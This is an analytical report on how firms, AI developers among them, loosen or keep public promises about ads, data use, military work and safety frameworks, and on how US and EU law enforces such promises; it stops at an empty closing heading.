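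At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how they would assess and manage severe risks. Four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. By December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from 12 of the 20. Of the other eight, six had published none, IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on a device.

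The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, had judged the same promise more harshly that February, finding that most of the original 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, had not fully kept it. Both results can be right because a company can publish a framework that leaves out something it promised to include.

Publishing a framework also does not show that a company follows it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 documents against standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was about 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all its peers would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores. The paper also found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them.

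Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to June 3, 2026. They concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause and reversed earlier bans on military uses. Anthropic still received the highest overall grade, a C+.

The grades are useful evidence of direction, but they cover safety practices in general, not only whether companies keep their word. The institute also campaigns for strong action on AI risk, and several reviewers share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out. The evidence ended two months before OpenAI's pause, and that pause suggests that at least one weakened pledge still had some effect.

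The Midas Project also runs a tracker called Watchtower. The group's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that companies seem not to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model. Several of the cases since 2024 fit that description. But Watchtower tracks changes and violations, so it would probably miss a commitment that delayed a release without public notice.

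### What happens to privacy policies

Privacy policies also avoid the selection problem, because researchers can collect old versions whether or not anyone complained about them. Wagner analyzed website policies from 1996 to 2021 in *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (2022). Over that period, companies increasingly used location data and shared data with third parties they did not name. They also did a poor job of telling users when a policy changed.

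That trend fits the WhatsApp and DoubleClick cases, but it doesn't prove that companies' behavior loosened to the same degree. Laws increasingly required companies to disclose what they did, so some of the newly disclosed sharing may not have been new. Policies also got longer. *Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos et al., 2020), which draws on about a million policies from more than 130,000 websites, found that they roughly doubled in length over two decades.

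AI companies revise their policies often. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, compared 74 versions of 11 providers' privacy policies, up to August 2025, sentence by sentence and found 3,463 edits. OpenAI alone had 22 versions between February 2021 and June 2025, about one every two and a half months.

Many edits coincided with product launches. Until December 2023, Mistral, a French developer, stated that it "does not collect private or customer data". That month it launched products and replaced the sentence with a description of the data it collected. Providers also began training models on more kinds of data. Regulators prompted changes in the other direction, though more slowly. After Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI explained its legal grounds for using data and gave users more control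 over training.

Tao and colleagues sorted the edits by subject, not by whether they loosened or tightened a limit, so their count does not give a failure rate. It does show that the wording is short-lived, so a user who reads a policy when signing up may be relying on text that the company will replace within months.

### Responsible Care

AI companies' commitments are too recent for anyone to measure their long-term effects, but the US chemical industry made similar commitments in 1989. Public trust had fallen after accidents such as the 1984 disaster at Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, safety and dealings with neighbors that all its members had to adopt. Members set their own targets and assessed their own progress. The association could expel firms that ignored the codes, but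 it expelled none in the program's first decade.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether membership made a difference. They used data on the toxic emissions that factories must report to the US government, covering 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same industry.

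Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than other firms did, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. The safer conclusion is that they found no sign of a benefit, not that the program did harm. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so anyone who looked only at that decline could easily have credited the program.

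Later findings are mixed. Between 1988 and 2001, member plants seem to have polluted about 16% more than comparable plants outside the program. But they also seem to have had fewer accidents, by an estimated 0.66 to 2.99 per 100 plants each year. A voluntary program can evidently achieve one aim and fail at another. The program may have done better on accidents because firms have strong reasons of their own to prevent explosions.

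King and Lenox suggested that such programs need penalties from informed outsiders. Responsible Care required its members to get third-party certification from 2005, but this did not clearly help. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* found no discernible average effect on emissions across 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

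One possible reason is that the original codes required firms to adopt certain practices, not to cut pollution by a set amount, so a plant could pass an inspection without becoming cleaner. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says self-regulation works when impartial checks are combined with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation.

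Among AI firms too, those with the worst records may gain most from signing a public commitment, and checking their paperwork may not change their conduct. The chemical industry was unusually easy to study because the law required factories to publish their emissions. No comparable data exist on how often AI customers break use restrictions or how often developers stop them.

### The cases compared

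The table lists 31 limits from the cases above. It leaves out forecasts and descriptions that never ruled out a use, such as OpenAI's plan for releasing GPT-2 and Ring's 2019 statement about its doorbells. The years run from the promise to the first known change that allowed something the promise had excluded. "None" means no known loosening by early December 2026.

Firms loosened or dropped 18 of these limits and kept or tightened 12, and one outcome is disputed. Most of these cases became known through controversy, so the counts don't give a failure rate. If loosened limits were 16 times as likely to attract notice as kept ones, as in the example of the 100 promises, these counts would imply that firms loosen about 9% of their limits. If they were 1.5 times as likely, as with the climate targets, the figure would be about half.

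The table shows that even an old promise is not safe, since six limits were loosened or dropped after more than six years. Where AI developers loosened limits, they mostly did so within about two years. That does not show that they change their minds sooner than other firms, because most of their limits date from 2023 or later and are too recent to have lasted much longer.

The table also cannot show that commercial pressure causes firms to loosen limits, because many of the limits they kept faced the same pressure. Nearly all these promises were unilateral, so the table cannot show whether binding commitments last longer.

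| Limit | Form | Years to first loosening | Main pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oculus: no compulsory Facebook login (2014) | Founder's posts | 6.4 | New owner | Loosened; largely restored in 2022 |
| Oculus: no ads (2014) | Founder's posts | 7.1 | New owner's ad business | Loosened |
| WhatsApp: never sell personal information (2009) | Blog post | None | New owner's ad business | Kept on the wording |
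| WhatsApp: no change in data use after the sale (2014) | Executives' statements | 2.4 | New owner's ad business | Loosened |
| WhatsApp: no ads (2014) | Blog post | 11.3 | New owner's ad business | Loosened |
| WhatsApp: encrypted messages (by 2016) | Technical limit | None | Little | Kept |
| DeepMind: patient data separate from Google (2016) | Public statement | About 2 | Parent company's plans to expand | Loosened |
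| Toysmart: no sharing of customer data | Privacy policy | None | Bankruptcy | Kept after a lawsuit |
| Google: names separate from DoubleClick records (2008) | Privacy policy | About 8 | Ad revenue | Loosened |
| Facebook and Twitter: security phone numbers only for security | Implied when users gave numbers | Unclear | Ad revenue | Loosened |
| Google: no scanning of Gmail for ads (2017) | Announcement | None | Business customers favored the limit | Tightened |
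| OpenAI: independent answers, no sale of data to advertisers, ad-free paid plan (2026) | Blog post | None | Ad revenue | Kept so far |
| OpenAI: no ads near sensitive or regulated topics (2026) | Blog post | Under 1 | Ad revenue | Loosened in wording |
| Anthropic: no ads in Claude (2026) | Announcement | None | Little so far | Kept so far |
| Meta: move away from broad face identification (2021) | Blog post | None | Smart glasses | Kept, narrowly |
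| Axon: no face matching on body cameras (2019) | Public statement | 6.5 | Police market | Loosened |
| Amazon: no police use of face comparison (2020) | Public statement and terms | None | Police market | Tightened |
| IBM: no general-purpose face recognition (2020) | Statement to Congress | None | Government contract | Kept on the wording |
| OpenAI: no military use | Usage policy | Unclear | Defense market | Loosened |
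| OpenAI: no weapons use (2024) | Usage policy | 2.1 | Pentagon contract | Loosened for the Pentagon |
| Google: no AI for weapons (2018) | Published principles | 6.7 | Defense market and rivals | Dropped |
| Meta: no military use of Llama (2023) | Acceptable use policy | About 1 | Defense market | Loosened for the US and allies |
| Anthropic: other limits on military use | Government usage policy | Unclear | Pentagon | Loosened |
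| Anthropic: no mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | Government usage policy | None | Pentagon threats | Kept |
| Anthropic: no political advocacy (2024) | Usage policy | 1.3 | Users' legitimate political work | Loosened twice |
| OpenAI: no political campaigning | Usage policy | None | Little known | Kept |
| Anthropic: no training on consumer chats by default | Company policy | About 2 | Demand for training data | Loosened |
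| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind (2023) | Published policy | 1.1 | Rivals | Loosened, then replaced |
| OpenAI: first Preparedness Framework (2023) | Published policy | About 1 | Rivals | Loosened |
| OpenAI: pause at Critical risk (2025) | Published policy | None | Rivals | Kept in August 2026 |
| Anthropic: Mythos-class release only with strong safeguards (2026) | Blog posts | Disputed | Revenue and rivals | Disputed |

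## Why are promises loosened?

A firm can sincerely make a promise at launch and still have good reason to break it a few years later. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the best plan to announce in advance is not the best one to follow once other people have acted on it. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a government that does not want houses in a flood plain. If people believed the government would never build dams, nobody would move in. But once the houses exist, the government does best to protect them. People foresee this, so they build the houses, and then the government builds the dams.

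Patents raise the same problem. Inventors do the work because they expect a patent, but once the invention exists, it would be more efficient to let everyone copy it. Kydland and Prescott stressed that the problem arises even when each decision takes the whole future into account, because nothing makes later decision-makers consider how their choices affect what people expected earlier.

A messaging app that rules out ads may win people who would otherwise hesitate to join. Once they and their friends have joined, the firm has gained most of the promise's benefit but still forgoes advertising revenue. The firm's reason to keep the promise therefore weakens as it runs out of new users to attract.

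Users may stay even if they see the change coming. *Dynamic Privacy Choices* (Ichihashi, 2023) models a platform that earns more as it learns more about its users. The platform does best by protecting privacy at first and then gradually reducing the protection. Users stay active although they end up worse off, because each further loss of privacy matters less to someone who has little left, according to an earlier version of the paper (2022). The modelled platform commits to the decline in advance, so it breaks no promise. WhatsApp's data policy followed a similar path, but its executives had promised the opposite.

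Time inconsistency also hurts firms that intend to keep their word, because wary customers will doubt them too. *Privacy Can Arise Endogenously in an Economic System with Learning Agents* (2024) models a seller that can gain from being able to commit credibly to privacy, for example through a privacy law.

A firm can also make its promise believable by staking something it would lose if it broke its word. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, called this a hostage. According to the survey *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, a hostage can bind the person who gives it, compensate the other side and signal good intentions. The firms in the cases above staked little of this kind. Facebook lost little by deleting its face templates in 2021, because it could compute new ones from the photos it kept. WhatsApp's encryption comes closer to a hostage, because Meta would have to redesign the app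 before it could read people's messages.

### When is a promise worth keeping?

A simple condition shows when a firm that cares only about money will keep a promise:

g/(1−δ) ≤ p[F + L/(1−δ)]

The yearly profit from loosening the limit is g, and the yearly loss from customers who leave is L. The chance that the firm is caught and punished is p, and the fine is F. The weight the firm puts on next year's money compared with this year's is δ, and dividing by 1−δ adds up all future years, each counting for less than the one before. The left side is what the firm gains by loosening the limit, and the right side is what it can expect to lose.

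In an invented example, loosening earns the firm $1 billion a year, δ is 0.9, the chance of punishment is one half, and lost business costs $0.3 billion a year. The gain is then worth $1 billion divided by 0.1, or $10 billion, and the lost business adds up to $3 billion in the same way. The firm keeps its promise only if half the sum of the fine and the $3 billion is at least $10 billion, so the fine must be at least $17 billion. For comparison, Facebook's 2019 penalty from the FTC was $5 billion.

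The next table changes one of the invented figures at a time.

| Change to the example | Smallest fine that deters the firm |
|---|---|
| None | $17 billion |
| Punishment is certain | $7 billion |
| The chance of punishment is one in ten | $97 billion |
| No customers leave | $20 billion |
| Lost custom costs $2 billion a year | No fine needed |
| The firm profits from loosening for only two years | $0.8 billion |

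A single fine is a weak deterrent here because the firm pays it once but profits every year. At these figures, a one-time fine of $1 billion hurts the firm only as much as losing $0.1 billion a year. Ending the profit early, for example by making the firm reverse the change, is a much stronger deterrent.

The condition leaves out much of what matters to real firms. Executives may keep a promise because they believe in it, and employees may resign or protest if the firm drops it, as Google's did over military work in 2018. A firm rarely knows p or L in advance, but these costs and benefits can still influence its decision even if it never calculates them.

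### Six causes

Six causes recur in the cases, and most of them work by changing one of these terms.

A new owner may gain more from loosening a limit than the old owner would have. WhatsApp users' phone numbers were of little use for advertising while the app sold no ads, but they were valuable to Facebook. New owners do not loosen every limit, though. WhatsApp's encryption did not get in the way of selling ads, and it became stronger under Facebook. The digital rights group EFF still called it strong during the 2021 dispute over data.

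When a rival already does what a firm promised not to do, the firm may lose fewer customers by following, since they have nowhere better to go, and may fall behind if it holds back. Anthropic cited the risk of falling behind when it replaced its promise to pause training. But when OpenAI brought ads to ChatGPT, Anthropic promised to keep them out of Claude and advertised the difference. 9to5Mac reported that Claude then entered the top ten of the US App Store for the first time, on February 13, 2026. Refusing ads can be a selling point because customers notice them, whereas few would notice a pause in training.

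The need for revenue helps explain why OpenAI, which expected a large loss in 2026, loosened some of its limits on ads within months. This need is strongest in bankruptcy, when a firm has no future customers to lose and L falls to zero. But it can also lead a firm to tighten a limit. Google stopped scanning Gmail for ad targeting in 2017 partly because the practice could deter companies that might pay for email.

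A large customer can suddenly make loosening profitable. OpenAI gave up its blanket ban on weapons work for one buyer, the Pentagon. Anthropic refused the same customer, and the Pentagon punished it for keeping its promise. The condition above covers this case only if g includes the losses a firm avoids by loosening its limits, which Anthropic put at up to several billion dollars for 2026. Anthropic did gain some customers, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, reported that Claude reached first place that weekend. But Anthropic could hardly have counted on that when it refused, so expected profit alone does not easily explain the decision.

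Sometimes a promise is easy to loosen because the firm already has what it needs for the new use. Facebook and Twitter held millions of phone numbers that users had given them for security, and matching these with advertisers' lists took little work. But Amazon has kept its pause on police use of its face comparison software for more than six years, even though the software has been ready throughout and lifting the pause would take little more than a change to its terms.

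Vague wording lowers the risk of punishment, because critics cannot show that the firm broke its word. OpenAI never defined the "narrow" ad targeting it said it would prevent. WhatsApp's privacy policy, as quoted by the tracking site ConductAtlas (2026), states that the company has "no intention to introduce" further types of ads but will update the policy if it does. WhatsApp is predicting what it will do and promising only to give notice if that changes. Even clear promises can be broken, as when Facebook broke Luckey's promise that people would not need a Facebook account to use the Rift.

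### Do users leave?

How much a firm loses by breaking a promise depends heavily on how many customers leave. A well-known example came in January 2021, when WhatsApp told users to accept its new data policy or stop using the app. More than five million people downloaded Signal in one weekend, according to data from the analytics firm Appfigures reported by Gizmodo. Some of them were reacting to a false rumor that Facebook could now read their messages. People also followed their friends. *Narratives* (2022), a study of online privacy discussions, quotes a WhatsApp user who switched because many friends had.

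Most people stayed on WhatsApp despite the new policy. Researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark found that about 26% of the users they studied wanted to switch because of it, but only about a quarter of those succeeded. Just 0.5% uninstalled WhatsApp. According to their paper, *Are we really free to choose how we communicate online?*, installing another app was easy but leaving WhatsApp was hard, mainly because people's contacts were still there. Other apps also lacked some of WhatsApp's functions.

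The 0.5% figure suggests that the invented example overstated the loss. If a service lost income in proportion to the users who uninstalled it, it would need to earn $60 billion a year for the loss to reach $0.3 billion. People who stay but use the app less would add to the loss, as would people who never join, and uninstall counts include neither group.

The discussion site Reddit lost a larger share of one group of users. In 2023 it started charging for access to its data, which forced several popular apps for reading the site to close. *Reddit Rehab* (Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues, 2025) followed 9,125 people who had posted in forums about those apps. About 22% of the apps' users left Reddit for good, as did 45% of those who had publicly threatened to leave. The study found no discernible effect on the site as a whole, probably because the official app offered the same content.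 It also cites an estimate that 2.26% of Twitter users deleted their accounts after Elon Musk bought the company.

Threats to leave therefore overstate how many people go. In October 2024, X (formerly Twitter) announced that its terms would allow it to train AI on users' posts. *How Do Terms of Service Influence Social Media Users Dynamics* (Liu, 2026), a master's thesis, found that engagement then fell and more people said they intended to move elsewhere. The thesis measured their intentions, not how many closed their accounts, so fewer may have left than said they would.

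Much of the other research concerns data breaches, which provide only indirect evidence about broken promises because a firm chooses to change a policy but usually does not choose to be breached. *Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information* (Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) found that digital payments in India fell by 9% relative to cash after a breach at a food delivery platform, but that the gap disappeared within three months. *When the Data Are Out* found that activity on a website for people seeking affairs showed signs of returning to normal by the third week after a breach there became public, even though exposure could wreck a marriage.

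Facebook faced a similar test in March 2018, when journalists revealed that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on up to 87 million users. *Reactions by Actual Data Breach Victims over Time* describes surveys of 380 Facebook users just before and after the company told them whether they were affected. The victims lost more trust than the others and became less inclined to stay, but the differences were small and disappeared within six months. The comparison cannot detect a loss of trust that both groups shared.

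Facebook's own figures are inconclusive. Firstpost reported that its monthly users in the US and Canada rose from 239 million to 241 million in the first quarter of 2018, but the scandal broke only about two weeks before the quarter ended. *Facebook Usage Falling After Privacy Scandals, Data Suggests* (Hern, 2019) reported that likes, shares and posts had fallen by almost 20% since April 2018, according to an analytics firm. Facebook said that other measures of use were still growing. People may have kept their accounts but shared less, which would hurt Facebook without reducing its user count.

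Medical data is an exception. A study of location records in Seattle, summarized in Public Citizen's *Study finds consumer medical data breaches can cause consumers to switch providers*, found that 77% of consumers made fewer visits after a breach, cutting them by 18%, and that the effect was still visible after ten months. About 9% switched to another brand. Health records are more sensitive than most data held by a social network, and patients can change clinics without their friends having to move too.

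AI assistants may also be easier to leave than messaging apps, because users can switch without their friends. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), a report from the app analytics firm Sensor Tower, found that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% in a day on February 28, 2026, after OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement. The report does not give the number of uninstalls, so the rise could have started from a very low level. On March 2 Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time, but ChatGPT's worldwide daily users rose by 3% that day, and its mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

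By June, ChatGPT's market share had fallen below 50% for the first time, although it still had more than a billion monthly users (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*). The ads and the Pentagon deal may not explain the decline, because 9to5Mac reported that Google's Gemini was already growing much faster in late 2025, before either of them.

### Other explanations

A firm may loosen a limit for reasons other than commercial pressure. It may have learned that the rule was too strict, users may not mind the new use, or the law may have changed. The table shows what outsiders would expect to see under each explanation.

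| Explanation | Expected evidence | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial pressure | The change comes shortly before a contract or product launch, and rules that cost the firm nothing survive | Mistral dropped its statement that it collected no private data in the month it launched products |
| The rule was too strict | The firm names the problem, changes only that part, and also loosens rules that nobody would pay it to loosen | Anthropic ended its broad ban on political advocacy but kept its rules against deceiving voters |
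| Users do not mind | Most people agree when the firm asks clearly and refusing costs them nothing | No clear case |
| The law changed | The firm loosens the limit only where the law changed, and soon afterward | OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" weeks after a Pentagon order, though an order is not a law |

Changes in the law explain few of the loosened limits. More often, the law kept a limit stricter in one place than in another, as with OpenAI's ads in Europe. Illinois reduced the damages under its biometric privacy law in 2024, but Ring still left the state out when it launched face recognition for its doorbells more than a year later.

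The first two explanations are harder to separate, because a rule that is too strict is often also expensive. Dates can fit several motives equally well, as with the Oculus login. Internal documents are better evidence of motive. The Meta memo about launching face recognition while its critics were busy showed that the company expected objections, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that users would not mind. Such documents usually become public only through leaks or lawsuits.

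*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) suggests that people who say they value privacy but act otherwise may discount the risk because they cannot tell how large it is, not because they are indifferent to it. This could also explain why so many people stay. If so, they need clearer information and a chance to reverse their choices more than they need protection from temptation.

Some people may also have given up on protecting their data. One researcher writing in The Conversation suggested that customers return after a breach because of privacy fatigue, the belief that trying to keep data secure is futile. The cryptographer Matthew Green made a similar point about WhatsApp's 2021 policy when he said, in a Wired quotation reposted by ArtsJournal, that users who eventually accept terms they had resisted are not necessarily happy with them. A fairer test would ask people directly and let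 them refuse without penalty. OpenAI has said it will ask European users to opt in before it personalizes their ads, and the share who agree would be better evidence of what they want than the number who keep using ChatGPT.

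## Which promises can a court or regulator enforce?

Few users leave when a firm breaks a promise, so a firm that loosens a limit faces a greater risk from legal action, provided that someone has the power to bring it. The table lists the main legal routes in the US and Europe.

| Route | Who can bring a case | What they must show | What the firm faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| US consumer protection law | The FTC, and state attorneys general under similar state laws | The firm misled people, or caused substantial harm they could not reasonably avoid | Mostly an order to stop, with fines for breaking the order |
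| US privacy lawsuits | Users, usually as a group | The firm invaded their privacy or broke a state privacy law | Damages |
| EU data protection law | Regulators, individuals, and groups acting for them | The firm had no legal basis for using the data, or used it for an incompatible purpose | An order to stop, a fine of up to 4% of turnover, compensation |
| Merger condition | The authority that approved the merger | The firm did not meet the condition | Fines, and loss of the approval |
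| Contract | The parties to it | The firm broke a term | Damages, or loss of the customer |

### Changing the rules for data a firm already has

The FTC enforces a general ban on deceptive and unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads people about something likely to affect their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that people cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. In 2004 the FTC applied both ideas for the first time to a firm that had changed its privacy policy, Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading course.

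Gateway had promised not to "sell, rent or loan" customers' personal information without their explicit consent, and not to give anyone information about children under 13. It had also promised to announce any material change and let customers opt out. According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2004), Gateway began renting out customers' details in April 2003, including their phone numbers and the age range and gender of their children, and marketers used them for mailings and sales calls. In June Gateway rewrote its policy to allow this. It did not alert customers, and it kept renting out data it had collected under the old promise. It earned $4,608 from the rentals before stopping around July 1.

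The FTC argued that Gateway deceived customers by renting out data it had promised not to share and by failing to announce that it had changed its privacy policy. The agency also argued that applying the new policy to data Gateway had already collected was unfair, even though the new policy openly allowed the sharing. Openly adopting a looser policy therefore does not by itself free a firm to use data it collected under a stricter one.

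Gateway settled without admitting that it had broken the law. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2004) explains that the company needed customers' opt-in consent before it could share the old data or apply any later material change to data it already held. The order was to last 20 years. Howard Beales, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said in the agency's announcement, "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played." The payment was a weak deterrent because Gateway gave up only what it had earned. A settlement binds only the firm that signs it, so the case is better evidence of how the FTC reads the law than of what a court would decide.

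The order did not stop Gateway from renting out data it collected later. People who give a firm data after a change can read the new terms first and refuse, so the firm has not misled them and they can avoid the harm. If every launch promise bound a firm forever, careful firms would promise less, and no firm could correct a rule that turned out badly. In her 2014 letter to Facebook and WhatsApp, Jessica Rich made much the same distinction between data collected before and after a change.

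The Gateway rule protects data a firm has already collected much better than it protects existing users. Someone who chose WhatsApp because it had no ads, and whose friends all use it, gains little from advance notice that ads are coming. A promise about ads or weapons is harder to fit under the rule, because a firm can drop the promise without touching any data it collected earlier. The FTC would have to argue that the firm misled people when it made the promise, or that leaving was so hard that they could not reasonably avoid the harm.

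### The 2024 warning and the FTC's recent cases

On February 13, 2024, FTC staff applied this reasoning to AI in a blog post, *AI (and other) Companies*. They warned that developers who need more data may turn to their own users, and may quietly loosen their privacy policies to avoid a backlash. Starting to train AI on users' data and telling them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" could be unfair or deceptive, they wrote. They cited Gateway and a 2023 case against a genetic testing company that had widened the range of firms with which it could share existing customers' data, without telling those customers or asking their consent.

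A developer can loosen a policy openly and without making the change retroactive. When Anthropic began training Claude on consumers' chats, for example, it asked users to choose whether to allow it and left out old chats unless the user resumed them. VentureBeat's *The FTC warned about quiet TOS changes for AI training* called the FTC's warning late because Google, for example, had already updated its privacy policy in July 2023.

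The warning is only guidance, which the FTC can withdraw. In September 2026 the agency rescinded an earlier policy that required health apps to tell users about breaches of their medical data, according to Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule*.

Under Andrew Ferguson, whom President Trump appointed chairman in 2025, the FTC has moved away from novel uses of its general ban. Perkins Coie's *Privacy Law Recap 2025* reports that the agency's leaders prefer established theories under specific laws, such as the children's online privacy law. The FTC usually cannot fine a firm for a first breach of the general ban, but some specific laws allow fines of $53,088 per violation per day, according to JD Supra's *FTC Enforcement Priorities*. A 2021 Supreme Court ruling also made it much harder for the agency to recover money for consumers under the general ban.

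The FTC still acts on broken privacy promises. In March 2026 it alleged that the dating app OkCupid had violated its own privacy policies by giving an unrelated company access to the personal data of millions of users, including photos and locations. The settlement bars OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas from misrepresenting their practices, but it requires neither payment nor deletion of the data, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, said the agency did not want to regulate privacy in advance through settlements and would issue guidance that it hoped companies would follow. The Gateway order went further by setting a rule for the company's future policy changes.

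In July 2026 the FTC, California and Utah sued Hims & Hers, which sells medical care online, alleging that it shared customers' health information with advertising platforms, contrary to its privacy statements (MediaPost, *FTC Charges Hims And Hers With Duping Consumers Over Privacy, Billing*, 2026). The suit also includes claims about billing (PYMNTS, *FTC Lawsuit Signals Regulatory Linkage of Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). In August the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 for falsely claiming to offer an AI marketing service based on "active listening".

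In the OkCupid, Hims & Hers and Cox cases, the FTC alleged that firms had made false statements. None of these cases relies on the agency's more ambitious argument that a firm can act unfairly by rewriting its policy and applying the new version to old data. AI developers who change their terms openly therefore face little risk of FTC action at present.

States and users can fill some of this gap. Nineteen states have comprehensive privacy laws (Francis, Hales and colleagues, *U.S. Privacy Enforcement in 2025*, 2026). In November 2026, FedEx agreed to pay California's privacy agency nearly $3 million (Law360, *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy Fine Over Ad Tracking*). The agency claimed that FedEx had shared website visitors' data with advertisers without telling the visitors or letting them opt out.

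Users cannot sue under the FTC Act, but they can bring privacy claims. In September 2025 a US jury ordered Google to pay $425 million in a class action filed in 2020, and Google said it would appeal. According to Syrenis' *Google Fined $425m in Latest Data Privacy Lawsuit* (2025), users alleged that Google kept collecting data through other companies' apps after they had switched off a tracking setting. A setting like this works as a promise to each user who changes it, and that promise is easier to prove than one made in a slogan.

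### Purpose limitation in Europe

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a firm must state a specific purpose when it collects personal data. It may later use the data for another purpose if the person consents, if certain laws allow it, or if the new purpose is compatible with the first. To decide whether two purposes are compatible, a firm must consider:

- how closely they are linked;
- the context of collection, including what people could reasonably expect;
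- how sensitive the data is;
- the possible consequences for the people concerned;
- safeguards such as encryption.

Under EU data protection law, a regulator can act when a firm uses personal data in a way that is incompatible with the purpose it was collected for, without showing that the firm misled anyone. The main difference from US law is that the firm cannot make an incompatible use lawful just by announcing it. A launch promise still matters because it shapes what people expect. WhatsApp's use of phone numbers to choose Facebook ads would have been hard to defend under this test, since connecting people with their friends has little to do with advertising and WhatsApp's founders had told users they wanted no part in ads. However, Ireland's 2021 fine against WhatsApp was for failing to tell people clearly enough how it used their data.

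In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice explained the test in a case about Digi, a Hungarian internet provider. Digi had copied customers' records into a test database to fix a fault, and a hacker got into it more than a year later. The court accepted that testing and repairs could be compatible with the original purpose of serving customers, but ruled that Digi could not keep the copy for longer than the work required. The rule therefore allows some routine reuse, and the hard cases concern uses such as advertising and AI training.

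The same court ruled against Meta in October 2024, in a case brought by Max Schrems and covered in noyb's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event. The court held that this did not entitle Meta to target ads at him using other data about his orientation, gathered from outside apps and websites. It also held that a platform may not use all its data for advertising without limits on the data's age or type. The court relied on data minimization, a related rule that a firm may use no more data than its purpose requires. The effect for users is similar, because Meta cannot put all the data it holds about a person to a new use.

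AI training has been harder to stop. Andrews reports in *Why terms of service should be on your AI governance radar* that in 2024 Meta paused its plans to train AI on users' posts after the British and Irish regulators raised concerns. Meta went ahead in the EU in May 2025, with an opt-out, after the regulators had won some changes and a court in Cologne had refused to block the training.

European cases can also take years. The French data protection regulator, CNIL, began checking Gmail and its advertising in October 2022 and did not fine Google until September 2025 (CNIL, 2025). The €325 million fine was partly for showing ads among people's emails without their consent. Google had never promised a Gmail without ads, so the case shows that European law can limit a firm even where it has made no promise.

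### Google's promise about Fitbit data

When Google announced in November 2019 that it would buy Fitbit, it promised not to use Fitbit's health and wellness data for Google ads. The promise was unilateral, much like those Facebook and WhatsApp made in 2014. The European Commission feared that the data would make Google's hold on online advertising even harder to challenge. According to 9to5Google's *Google says Fitbit deal is 'about devices, not data'* (2020), Google offered a binding pledge in July 2020 to avoid a four-month investigation. The Commission investigated anyway and approved the deal that December only on conditions.

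The European Commission's *Mergers* (2020) describes the conditions on Google's purchase of Fitbit. For ten years, Google may not use Europeans' Fitbit data for ads and must store it separately from the data it does use for ads. The Commission can extend these limits by up to ten more years. Its full decision defines the data covered and requires Google to log which people and services gain access to it.

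Google must also pay for an independent trustee to monitor its compliance. The European Commission approved the London branch of ING Bank for this role in January 2021, according to the Commission's *Monitoring Trustee in Case M.9660*. The trustee audits Google every six months, reports to the Commission, and can demand access to Google's records, staff and premises. If Google breaks the ban on ad use, the approval of the merger no longer applies, and the Commission can also impose fines. Google can ask to change the terms, but the Commission can agree only in exceptional circumstances.

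The limit seems to have held for almost six years. Google says in its *FAQs on privacy*, updated in May 2026, that it still keeps the commitment, and no regulator has announced a breach. This is moderately good evidence, but the trustee's reports go to the Commission rather than the public, so outsiders have to assume that the Commission would act on a bad one.

Google has meanwhile found other uses for the data. Since May 2026, people have needed a Google account to use Fitbit. They can opt in to an AI coach that uses their health data, and can separately agree to let the data be used in research, including AI training. Google may also use their Fitbit activity to personalize promotions for its own products. None of this clearly breaks a promise about Google Ads, but some users would probably be surprised that the promise doesn't cover personalized promotions.

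The Commission's ban on using Fitbit data for ads doesn't address transfers of that data outside the EU. In 2023 noyb complained to three European regulators that Fitbit forced new users to agree to such transfers. The Commission's decision also covers only European users, so a Fitbit owner in the US mostly has to rely on Google's promise.

Google offered the Australian competition regulator, the ACCC, a nearly identical undertaking. The ACCC rejected it in December 2020 because it doubted that anyone could effectively monitor and enforce such a long-term promise in Australia. The two regulators therefore disagreed about whether the promise could be enforced.

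### Promises about conduct and forced sales

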